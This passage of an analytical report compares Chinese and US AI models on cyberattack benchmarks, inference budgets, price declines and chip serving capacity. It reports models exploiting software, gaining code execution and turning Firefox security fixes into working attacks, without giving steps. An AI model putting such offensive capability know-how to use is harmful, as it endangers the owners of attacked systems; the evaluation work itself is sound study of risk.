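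Repeated attempts could make up for part of this difference. If K3 succeeds in 10 percent of runs, nine runs give a 61 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run of a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time. Needing nine runs could be acceptable to an attacker who has to get in only once. A company selling the capability would need about six times as many runs per completed task, because each success takes an average of ten runs at a 10 percent success rate and about 1.7 at 60 percent. The factor of six is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

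Extra attempts help only where the model has some chance of success. On ExploitBench, K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any program on the target and is the most serious outcome the benchmark measures.

It is also unclear whether K3 and GLM-5.2 would have got further through the network with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a test's limits on turns or time can cause an apparent plateau. AISI adds that a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. A model that uses many tokens per step may reach the limit while still making progress. Runs with 200 or 300 million tokens would help separate these cases.

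dualuse, a site about AI and security research, ran V4 Pro and the older GLM-5.1 on ten attempts to break into test systems, with budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens. The two models approach the problems differently, so one can succeed where the other fails. Used together, with twice the tokens, they matched Claude Opus 4.7 by dualuse's account. A follower can thus gain from parallel attempts by different models as well as from repeated attempts by one, although ten scenarios are a small sample.

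Outside security, claims about equal token use come mainly from developers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding "under similar token consumption". CAISI disagreed, having measured GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In security, newer Chinese models have not clearly shortened the lag either. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on the security version of Epoch's index.

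### The claim that the gap is a matter of weeks

By contrast, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote after the release of Kimi K3 that the conventional lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. It ranked Moonshot's K3 above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so K3 had overtaken a frontier model that was 12 weeks old. Moonshot's own figures were more favourable. They put K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up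 to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), but Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish.

The gap on the Intelligence Index was still small in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 60 points for both GLM-5.3 and K3, 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Two months earlier, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 had 51 points and Opus 4.8 had 56. Scores from different months are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score had risen to 53 by August. The three-point gap in August is also weak evidence of how large the gap will be after the next round of American releases.

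These scores come from each model at its highest reasoning setting, so they do not show how performance changes with the budget. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, compared with $0.44 for GLM-5.2, so some of its improvement may have come from using more tokens, though a higher price per token would also raise the cost.

The estimates in weeks and in months partly measure different things. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model, then grows with each frontier release until the follower releases another. Fedasiuk wrote just after a release, while Epoch AI averaged over every day in a five-month period. The lag also depends on which frontier model is used for comparison. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated from the Intelligence Index that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, was already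 nine points ahead.

K3's results also varied by task, with strong results on broad indexes and coding tests and weak ones on long attacks and the hardest software exploits. It may be fair to say that K3 lags by weeks on much everyday work, but not on those security tasks. Fedasiuk told reporters, in an article carried by The Nightly, that if Chinese models kept improving, "the race will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it." By then, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers.

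### What a single demonstration costs

A follower that wants to show a result once needs little money for tokens. V4-Pro's top list price is 6 yuan (about $0.83) per million tokens, so a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs at most about $83, and five runs cost at most about $415.

The actual bill is probably much lower. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with V4-Pro costs $1.19, about one-seventieth of that ceiling. This is likely because an agent resends the record of its work to the model at every step, so most of the tokens are text the model has already processed. Providers can store the results of that processing and charge far less for repeated text. Using the same method, AISI estimated that a run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

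List prices can differ from the cost of the computing, however, because a provider may sell below cost to win customers or charge well above it to pay for research and training. V4-Pro's prices have also changed more than once. AISI based its estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, and it notes that real compute costs may differ.

The comparison shifts in the followers' favour when models are given equal money instead of equal tokens. The $85 for one Opus run would pay for almost two runs of GLM-5.2 or about 70 of V4-Pro. AISI did not test whether 70 runs would take V4-Pro further than ten did. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the follower cost less. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

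The price advantage is much less clear against a small American model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks and found V4 cheaper on five. V4's cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

A useful demonstration can be cheap even if it costs more than a benchmark run. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which almost any laboratory or criminal group could afford. Token prices are therefore no serious obstacle to matching a frontier model in a demonstration, provided that the follower already has a model capable of the task.

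### Why a lag does not reveal its cause

The followers' own supply of inference chips at the time of testing hardly affected the results of AISI's and CAISI's tests. AISI set equal token budgets, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. When a Chinese model did worse under these conditions, the reason was the model itself or how the testers ran it.

Training compute is one possible source of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro. Its estimate for GPT-5, a model more than eight months older, is nearly seven times as high, at 6.6 × 10^25, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks, so the estimates for Chinese models may also be inconclusive.

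Distillation can shorten a follower's lag without giving it more compute, so a short lag does not show that compute is unimportant. It may also make a follower's abilities uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in security. This is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards that block many requests for attacks, so K3 could have learned ordinary programming from them but much less about building exploits. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, however, argues that distillation is not the main reason for that model's progress. GLM-5.3 overtook K3 on many benchmarks with about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of K3's 2.8 trillion, so differences in data and training methods probably matter as well.

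The way testers run a model also affects its score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. When the gap is only a few months, such choices can change which older model a follower appears to match.

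A test to isolate the effect of inference compute would run each follower and several frontier models at budgets from perhaps 1 million to several hundred million tokens, with software adapted to each model. If the follower's score levelled off early, more inference chips would not close the gap. If its score kept rising but it needed several times as many tokens for the same result, the follower could match the frontier in a demonstration but would need the extra compute each time a customer used it.

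## Whether a gap in test-time compute lasts: theory and price data

A frontier developer that can spend 100 times as much inference compute per problem as a follower will usually get better results at first. This advantage lasts only if the extra compute keeps giving it better results than the follower as both budgets grow, and if the cost of a given result does not fall fast enough for the follower to afford it. Mathematical work shows when performance converges as budgets grow, and price records show how quickly a given result becomes cheaper.

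### When unequal budgets lead to equal performance

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies two developers whose computing power grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both, but only the richer developer also raises its spending every year, so the ratio of their computing power keeps growing. The paper works out when the difference in their performance shrinks to zero anyway.

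They describe a performance metric as a function P(C), which gives the performance that a developer gets from an amount of compute C. The function must be smooth and must never fall as compute rises, since a developer can always go back to an earlier model that did better. Both developers start with the same compute, C₀. Each year the poorer one multiplies its compute by a, and the richer one by a larger number b. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if, for every C₀ and every b > a > 1,

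P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

The gap disappears in the long run, no matter how much the growth rates differ. Every other metric is "mighty", meaning the gap may settle at a fixed size or keep growing.

Their simplest theorem is that the gap disappears on every metric with an upper limit. Both developers' compute grows without end, so the performance of both rises towards that limit. Once the poorer developer is within one point of the limit, the richer one can be at most one point ahead. Benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100 percent, are the most common case.

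On a metric without an upper limit, the gap closes if and only if performance P(C) grows more slowly than the double logarithm of compute, log log C, so that P(C)/log log C approaches zero. This is extremely slow growth. After t years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are t·log b + log C₀ and t·log a + log C₀, and their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference. If one developer's compute grows 100-fold a year (b = 100) and the other's tenfold (a = 10), the difference in log log C approaches log 2, or about 0.69. The proof also requires a technical condition that excludes irregular growth.

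Few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by the same amount each time a developer squares its compute, for example from a million operations to a trillion and then to a trillion trillion. If a measure has no ceiling and gains a fixed amount from every tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the two developers widens forever.

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to inference budgets. They compare two models with equally effective training, but one model's token budget grows faster because its owner spends more each year. Benchmark accuracy has an upper limit, so the accuracy gap still closes.

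Equal training is a strong assumption for a follower, because a weaker model may level off at a lower score. The theorem therefore applies best to a follower that has a comparable model and lacks only the compute to run it at length.

### A worked example with repeated attempts

The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts shows how one metric can converge while a closely related one does not. Suppose two developers run equally good models, a program can recognise a correct answer, and the share of problems solved in k attempts is

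pass@k = exp(−2·k^−0.3)

The values 2 and 0.3 are illustrative and do not describe a particular model. The follower makes one attempt per problem and solves 14 percent, while the frontier developer makes 100 attempts and solves 61 percent. Later, both can make 10,000 times as many attempts, so the follower solves 88 percent with 10,000 attempts per problem and the frontier developer solves 97 percent with a million. The frontier developer still has 100 times as much compute, but its lead has shrunk from 47 percentage points to 9.

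The ratio of the two failure rates, however, rises from 2.2 (86 percent for the follower against 39 percent for the frontier developer) to 3.8 (11.9 percent against 3.1 percent). When k is large, the failure rate is close to 2·k^−0.3, so making 100 times as many attempts divides it by 100^0.3, or about 4, and the ratio levels off near that number.

This calculation holds the ratio of budgets at 100, but in the theory the ratio grows. The table applies the same formula to a follower whose attempts increase tenfold a year and a frontier developer whose attempts increase 100-fold a year, both starting from one attempt. These rates are deliberately high so that the pattern is visible within a few years.

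| Year | Follower's attempts | Frontier's attempts | Follower's score | Frontier's score | Gap in points | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 61% | 88% | 28 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 78% | 97% | 19 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 88% | 99% | 11 | 15 |

The gap in scores widens before it narrows. Fogelson and colleagues show that this is the general pattern for metrics that converge. The ratio of failure rates roughly doubles every year, without limit.

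Convergence can also take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this for training compute with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 50 percent success. They compare two developers that both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, one with a fixed budget and a richer one that triples its spending every year. For both, chips improve 1.36-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The developer with the fixed budget advances at about 55 percent of the richer developer's pace. According to their published formula, the gap in success on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028 and falls below 10 points only in late 2032.

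Fogelson and colleagues describe these figures as stylised estimates, and so far the figures have overstated how far real followers lag. The same assumptions put the fixed-budget developer about 1.6 years behind the frontier by October 2026, but earlier that year Epoch AI measured a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models. Chinese laboratories do not have fixed budgets, and they can learn from the outputs of frontier models.

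### What users value: score, failure rate, task length or rank

Whether a lasting difference in compute matters to users depends on which measure reflects the value they get. A score is the right measure when performance beyond a certain level adds little value. A cheap smartphone can now defeat any human chess player, so someone who wants only to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program. Fogelson and colleagues give the similar case of a software engineer who checks a model's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. As success approaches 100 percent, the engineer notices less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The same applies to some dangerous capabilities. Once a follower's model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps towards a biological weapon, further improvement at the frontier barely changes the danger.

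Failure rates matter more when errors are serious or the volume of work is large. At the later scores in the worked example, a company that gives a model a million tasks a day would have to deal with about 119,000 failures using the follower's service and 31,000 using the frontier developer's. The follower's service would fail nearly four times as often, although its score is only about nine points lower.

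Long tasks turn small differences in failure rate into large differences in reach. If a task has n independent steps, each with failure rate ε, the length at which a model succeeds with probability q is approximately

n ≈ −log(q) / ε

Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can complete. With the later failure rates in the example, the follower has an even chance of finishing about 5 steps in a row, and the frontier developer about 22. Fogelson and colleagues describe a second engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. This engineer keeps benefiting from more compute after the first has stopped noticing a benefit. Real agents can sometimes detect and repair their mistakes, so their steps are not fully independent.

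In a contest, even a tiny lead can decide the outcome. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins every time, even as the scores converge. The framework does not cover such cases directly, because the reward depends on several developers' performance. Computer security involves both tasks with a fixed standard, such as reproducing a known flaw, and contests, such as finding a flaw before the defender repairs it.

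Extra inference compute may stop helping even on measures with no limit in principle. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments with board games in which playing strength levelled off as programs searched for longer, and they point to sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure of task length. If a model levels off like this, a follower running the same model will eventually catch up in task length too, so a lasting gap would have to come from better training.

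### Fewer copies and less valuable weights

The convergence theorems compare performance on a single task. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when a developer spends a growing inference budget on more tasks, with the same compute for each. Matching a frontier developer's service depends on this case, which Toby Ord addressed in a 2025 argument.

Ord first made this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a Forethought essay from February 2025, and revised it that October in a technical report for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Inference scaling reduces the number of copies that the same chips can run. It also makes a model's weights worth less on their own, because someone who downloads or steals them avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference on every task. For anyone running the model at the scale of a leading service, inference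 would make up most of the total cost.

The February essay concluded that open-weight models could become "much less valuable for their users". In the October report, Ord claimed only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of these models. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since outside hosts can supply chips and some users need a model for only a few tasks.

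Other parts of Ord's argument favour followers. Developers can spread inference over several sites more easily than training, so a follower does not need one very large data centre. A company with high costs for each additional user also gains less from being large, which might leave more room for smaller competitors.

Extra inference can partly replace training, too. Forethought gives a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute:

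effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

By this rule, 100 times as much inference is equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training. A follower with one-seventh of the frontier's training compute, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro compared with GPT-5, would need about 16 times as much inference per task to compensate. That is manageable in a test but would be very expensive in a large service. The rule doesn't account for differences in algorithms and data, and it fails once a model plateaus.

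In December 2025, Ord added that discussions of the increasingly long tasks AI can do left out the cost of performing them. He calculated that since GPT-2, models had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If costs continued to rise this way, a model might be able to do a week's work but cost more than the person it replaced.

Redwood Research distinguishes between larger tasks and costlier ones, which suggests a less worrying possibility that cost may rise only in proportion to the work. Beyond the task length where that holds, it suggests that a model might need eight times as much compute to double the length of task it can complete, if the work is easy to check.

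A developer with 100 times as much compute per task can take on tasks 100 times as long if the compute needed is proportional to task length, but only about 4.6 times as long if each doubling of length takes eight times the compute. A follower with enough compute for the full length of a task would therefore lose relatively little by lacking the much larger budgets beyond that.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from better models working at a similar fraction of human cost, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. If so, followers needed better models more than they needed larger inference budgets. Redwood's account of 2025 is a judgement that it did not test.

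### How quickly a fixed result becomes cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's point that developers pay for inference each time a model is used, but disputes that the burden lasts. Ord looked at the most advanced models at release. Later models often reach the same result at much lower cost, because they are smaller, reason more concisely or run on better chips and software.

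In Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that result with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the price of the result fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI puts the general trend at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that an AI system could do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

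A larger study supports that range. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on a benchmark by the lowest prices available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, to estimate how much the cost of a given score fell each year. For models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell about five- to tenfold a year on science questions and mathematics. The average decline was similar for software engineering, but that estimate used only 21 data points. Across all models, including poor-value ones, costs fell about half as fast.

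The average hides large differences between easy and hard results. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. This pattern favours followers, because test-time scaling matters most for high scores.

The newest estimate, by Roodman (2026) in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, is of an even faster decline, about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond.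 Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that this cost fell by about 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter after two years. These rates are equivalent to annual declines of about 75-fold and less than fivefold. They suggest that the first provider may be able to charge extra for a scarce capability until competitors arrive. Part of the early decline would then come from shrinking profit margins, not from a reduction in the number of chips needed.

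Price indexes that cover the whole market show a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines list prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. It did not clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks that might have leaked into models' training data, the central estimates of the annual decline dropped to around 30 percent.

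These figures measure something different from Epoch AI's. An index of the whole market includes many models that a careful buyer would avoid, and a price per token does not reflect reductions in the number of tokens a task requires. Price per completed task would be the better comparison, but Zhu could not determine whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to be applied to all earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Zhu's November version therefore withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in August. The evidence for rapid declines thus comes mainly from benchmarks, where distilled models do unusually well. Epoch AI warns that these models seem more brittle on other work.

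### How long a hundredfold gap would take to close

If a result costs 100 times what a follower can afford, and its cost falls by the same factor each year, the delay is

years = log(100) / log(yearly factor)

| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Years until 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest band of scores | 31-fold | 1.3 |
| Roodman, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 1.8 |
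| Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI, upper end | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI, lower end | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest band of scores | 1.7-fold | 8.7 |

A tenfold gap would take half as long to close in each case. The hundredfold gap is a round number used for illustration, not a measured difference between any two companies.

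The estimate based on algorithms alone may be the most relevant for a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy better chips. Gundlach and colleagues obtained this estimate by using only open-weight models, whose hosts have little power to charge high margins, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a central value of 3.22-fold a year, with a wide 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Over that range, a hundredfold gap would take 2.4 to 10.7 years to close.

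Even savings from better algorithms may take compute to obtain. A developer can reduce inference compute by training a small model for longer, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A follower with few chips would have to give up other training to do this. It can avoid some of the extra compute by distilling a stronger model or adopting published methods.

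Frontier capability also advances during the delay. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. By the time a follower can afford to match a result from two years ago, frontier developers are spending more to reach new ones.

Suppose that costs fall tenfold a year, the follower's budget per task stays fixed, and frontier developers triple what they spend on their best results each year. The follower can afford a result that costs 100 times its budget after two years. The next year's best result costs 300 times that budget, so the follower must wait about two and a half years to afford it. If the follower also triples its budget annually, it matches every new result about 1.4 years late and so never reaches the current frontier.

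A follower can pay the initial price to demonstrate a capability once. The delays in the table matter mainly when the follower wants to match a service, because it then has to pay for every customer's use. Even then, a low price per task does not show how many tasks the follower's chips can handle.

The follower must also compete with cheaper versions of the frontier developers' own models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that this competition makes open models a smaller threat to frontier companies than they appear. GPT-5.6 Luna, which made the 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond so cheap, is an OpenAI model.

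## What it takes to serve a large model: engineering measurements

The number of tasks a provider can complete in a day depends on how fast its chips calculate, how much memory they have and how quickly they can read it. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, calculates slowly for a chip of its generation but has large, fast memory. How much such a chip limits a follower depends on the kind of work the follower's service does.

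### Prefill, decode and batching

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. For each token, it calculates keys and values, which are numbers it uses when processing later tokens, and stores them in the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it uses its weights and the cache of all the text so far, and adds an entry to the cache.

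Epoch AI estimates that each stage lasts as long as its calculations or its data movement, whichever is slower, because chips can do both at the same time. In its example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, runs on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia Blackwell chips. Every user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000.

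Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. The chips read the 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole group of prompts, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, but the calculations take about 1 millisecond per user. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 0.9 milliseconds.

Memory speed usually limits decode, because the chips must read the weights again for every token they write. This gives a lower bound on the time for one step:

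time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth

The rack reads 576 terabytes per second, so with one user, generating each token takes at least 0.87 milliseconds and a 1,000-token answer takes at least 0.87 seconds. Providers batch many users' requests so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. Each additional user adds about 0.28 gigabytes of cache to read. By Epoch AI's formula, 869 users would get their answers in 1.3 seconds, so the rack would produce 869 times as much text in 1.5 times the time.

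Beyond that number of users, a larger batch makes each user wait longer without increasing total output, because the calculations, including the prefill of the next requests, take longer than reading data from memory. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is only 130 users because attention requires more arithmetic.

Real chips are slower than these formulas suggest. When Epoch AI compared its estimates with 111 measured runs of a closely related Kimi model, in the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second.

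### How many chips hold DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. In a four-bit format, each takes half a byte, so the weights would fill 0.8 terabytes, not counting users' caches. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, only the routed experts use this format. These are the parts of the network that the model switches between from token to token, and the dimensions in the paper imply that they hold about 97 percent of the parameters. The remaining parameters take more space each, so the total is somewhat above 0.8 terabytes.

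The table divides 0.8 terabytes by each chip's memory, using Nvidia's and Huawei's specifications. The last two columns assume a group of eight chips, the usual number in an Nvidia server.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed for the weights | Memory left for cache with eight chips | Time for eight chips to read the weights once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, smaller version | 96 GB | 9 | None (weights do not fit) | – |
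| H20, larger version | 141 GB | 6 | 328 GB | 21 ms |
| Blackwell GB200 | 186 GB | 5 | 690 GB | 13 ms |
| Blackwell GB300 | 288 GB | 3 | 1,500 GB | 13 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 6 | 352 GB | 25 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 7 | 224 GB | 63 ms |

Spheron, a cloud company, lists only 112 gigabytes for the 950PR, which would raise the number of chips needed to eight. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and the 950DT for decode and training.

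A laboratory can therefore run V4-Pro for a test on a single server. For a service, the reading times in the last column matter more. V4-Pro has 384 routed experts in each layer and uses six of them for each token, so a single user's request uses only a small part of the weights. But different users' tokens need different experts. If tokens were spread evenly across the experts, 100 tokens processed together would use about 79 percent of the experts in a layer, and 300 would use 99 percent. A busy server must therefore read nearly all the weights at every step. Eight 950PR chips could complete at most 16 such steps per second.

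Providers get around this limit by spreading the model over more chips, each of which then reads a smaller share. With 32 of the larger H20s, reading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds instead of 21, and more memory is free for users' caches. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. When the large model accepts the proposed tokens, one reading of the weights yields several tokens.

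### Speed for each user against total output

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, from August 2026, has the most detailed measurements of V4-Pro on export-limited chips. LMSYS is the organisation behind SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group adapted SGLang to run V4-Pro on H20 servers. They tested several configurations because the one that answers a single user fastest cannot serve the most users.

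The table shows results for decode on 16 of the larger H20s, with inputs of about 4,000 tokens.

| Requests per chip at the same time | Output tokens per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 4 | 237 | 59 |
| 8 | 397 | 50 |
| 16 | 584 | 37 |
| 32 | 760 | 24 |

Total output rises tenfold, while the speed each user gets falls to about a third. A follower with few chips can therefore serve many more people if users accept slower answers, but its service then no longer matches the frontier's.

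The trade-off between speed per user and total output per chip is even steeper on other hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, part of a benchmark series by a chip research company, reports 74 output tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek's older R1 model when each user gets 50 tokens per second. The highest output in any setting was 1,376 tokens per second per chip, more than 18 times as much. Serving more requests at once also lowers the cost per token. For DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia's B200, SemiAnalysis calculates a cost of about $0.01 per million tokens with roughly 175 simultaneous requests and $0.12 with about four.

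Long inputs reduce output per chip because each request's cache takes up more memory. At a million tokens of context, the 16-chip group could hold two requests per chip and produced 107 output tokens per second per chip. Spreading the model over 32 chips made room for four requests per chip and raised output to 177 tokens per second per chip, still less than a quarter of the 760 reached with short inputs.

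Adding chips to a group can raise or lower the output of each chip. In *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, output per server rises as a provider spreads the experts over more servers. But LMSYS found that under heavy load, a 16-chip group often produced 4 to 20 percent more per chip than a 32-chip group. In the larger group, more data had to travel between servers over slower links. Nvidia's 72-chip racks avoid much of this loss because all the chips share one fast network. Comparisons of single chips leave out this advantage.

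### Throughput on different chips

The H20 comes closest to matching newer chips when serving only one user. In the LMSYS study, eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second for a single request, compared with a reported 384 on Nvidia's B300. The B300 was 1.4 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and, at the precisions used, about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed. Decode for one user needs little arithmetic, so most of the B300's extra arithmetic speed went unused.

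Unlike decode speed, prefill speed depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic. The H20s processed at most 8,450 input tokens per second per server, or about 1,060 per chip. Reading a million-token prompt took 44 seconds on 32 chips. The study gives no comparable prefill figure for the B300, so the practical gap between the two chips is uncertain, but it is probably much larger than in decode.

Software also changes how much a chip can do. During the study, output on the H20s at 4,000 tokens of context and 32 requests per chip rose from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked V4-Pro on several kinds of chip for SemiAnalysis. On the B200, output at 50 tokens per second per user rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks, without hardware changes.

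At 2.17 kilowatts per B200, the later figure works out to about 1,090 tokens per second per chip, compared with 397 for the H20 at the same speed per user. The two figures are not directly comparable, though. The B200 test used 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, so if the 1,090 includes input tokens, only a ninth of it is output. The H20 figure leaves out the separate chips that handled prefill.

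How fast a chip serves a new model can depend heavily on software at first. On the day of V4-Pro's release, AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens per second, and AMD's engineers improved its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. Even in August, the MI355X fell behind the B200 when serving many requests, despite having 1.5 times as much memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

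Shan and colleagues write that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software worked well on the first day of DeepSeek's V4 release, and that DeepSeek served part of its traffic on Huawei chips from the start. A year earlier, only Nvidia's software had been ready for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned throughput would stay limited until Huawei shipped large systems of 950PR chips in the second half of the year.

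Estimates of what Ascend chips can do rest more on modelling than on measurement. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 of them could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day in theory, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after allowing for downtime and uneven demand. It concludes that one Nvidia B300 roughly matches the inference capacity of three to five Ascends. The Nvidia figure behind this ratio comes from a test with faster settings, shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips, so the ratio may favour Nvidia somewhat.

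### One day at DeepSeek in 2025

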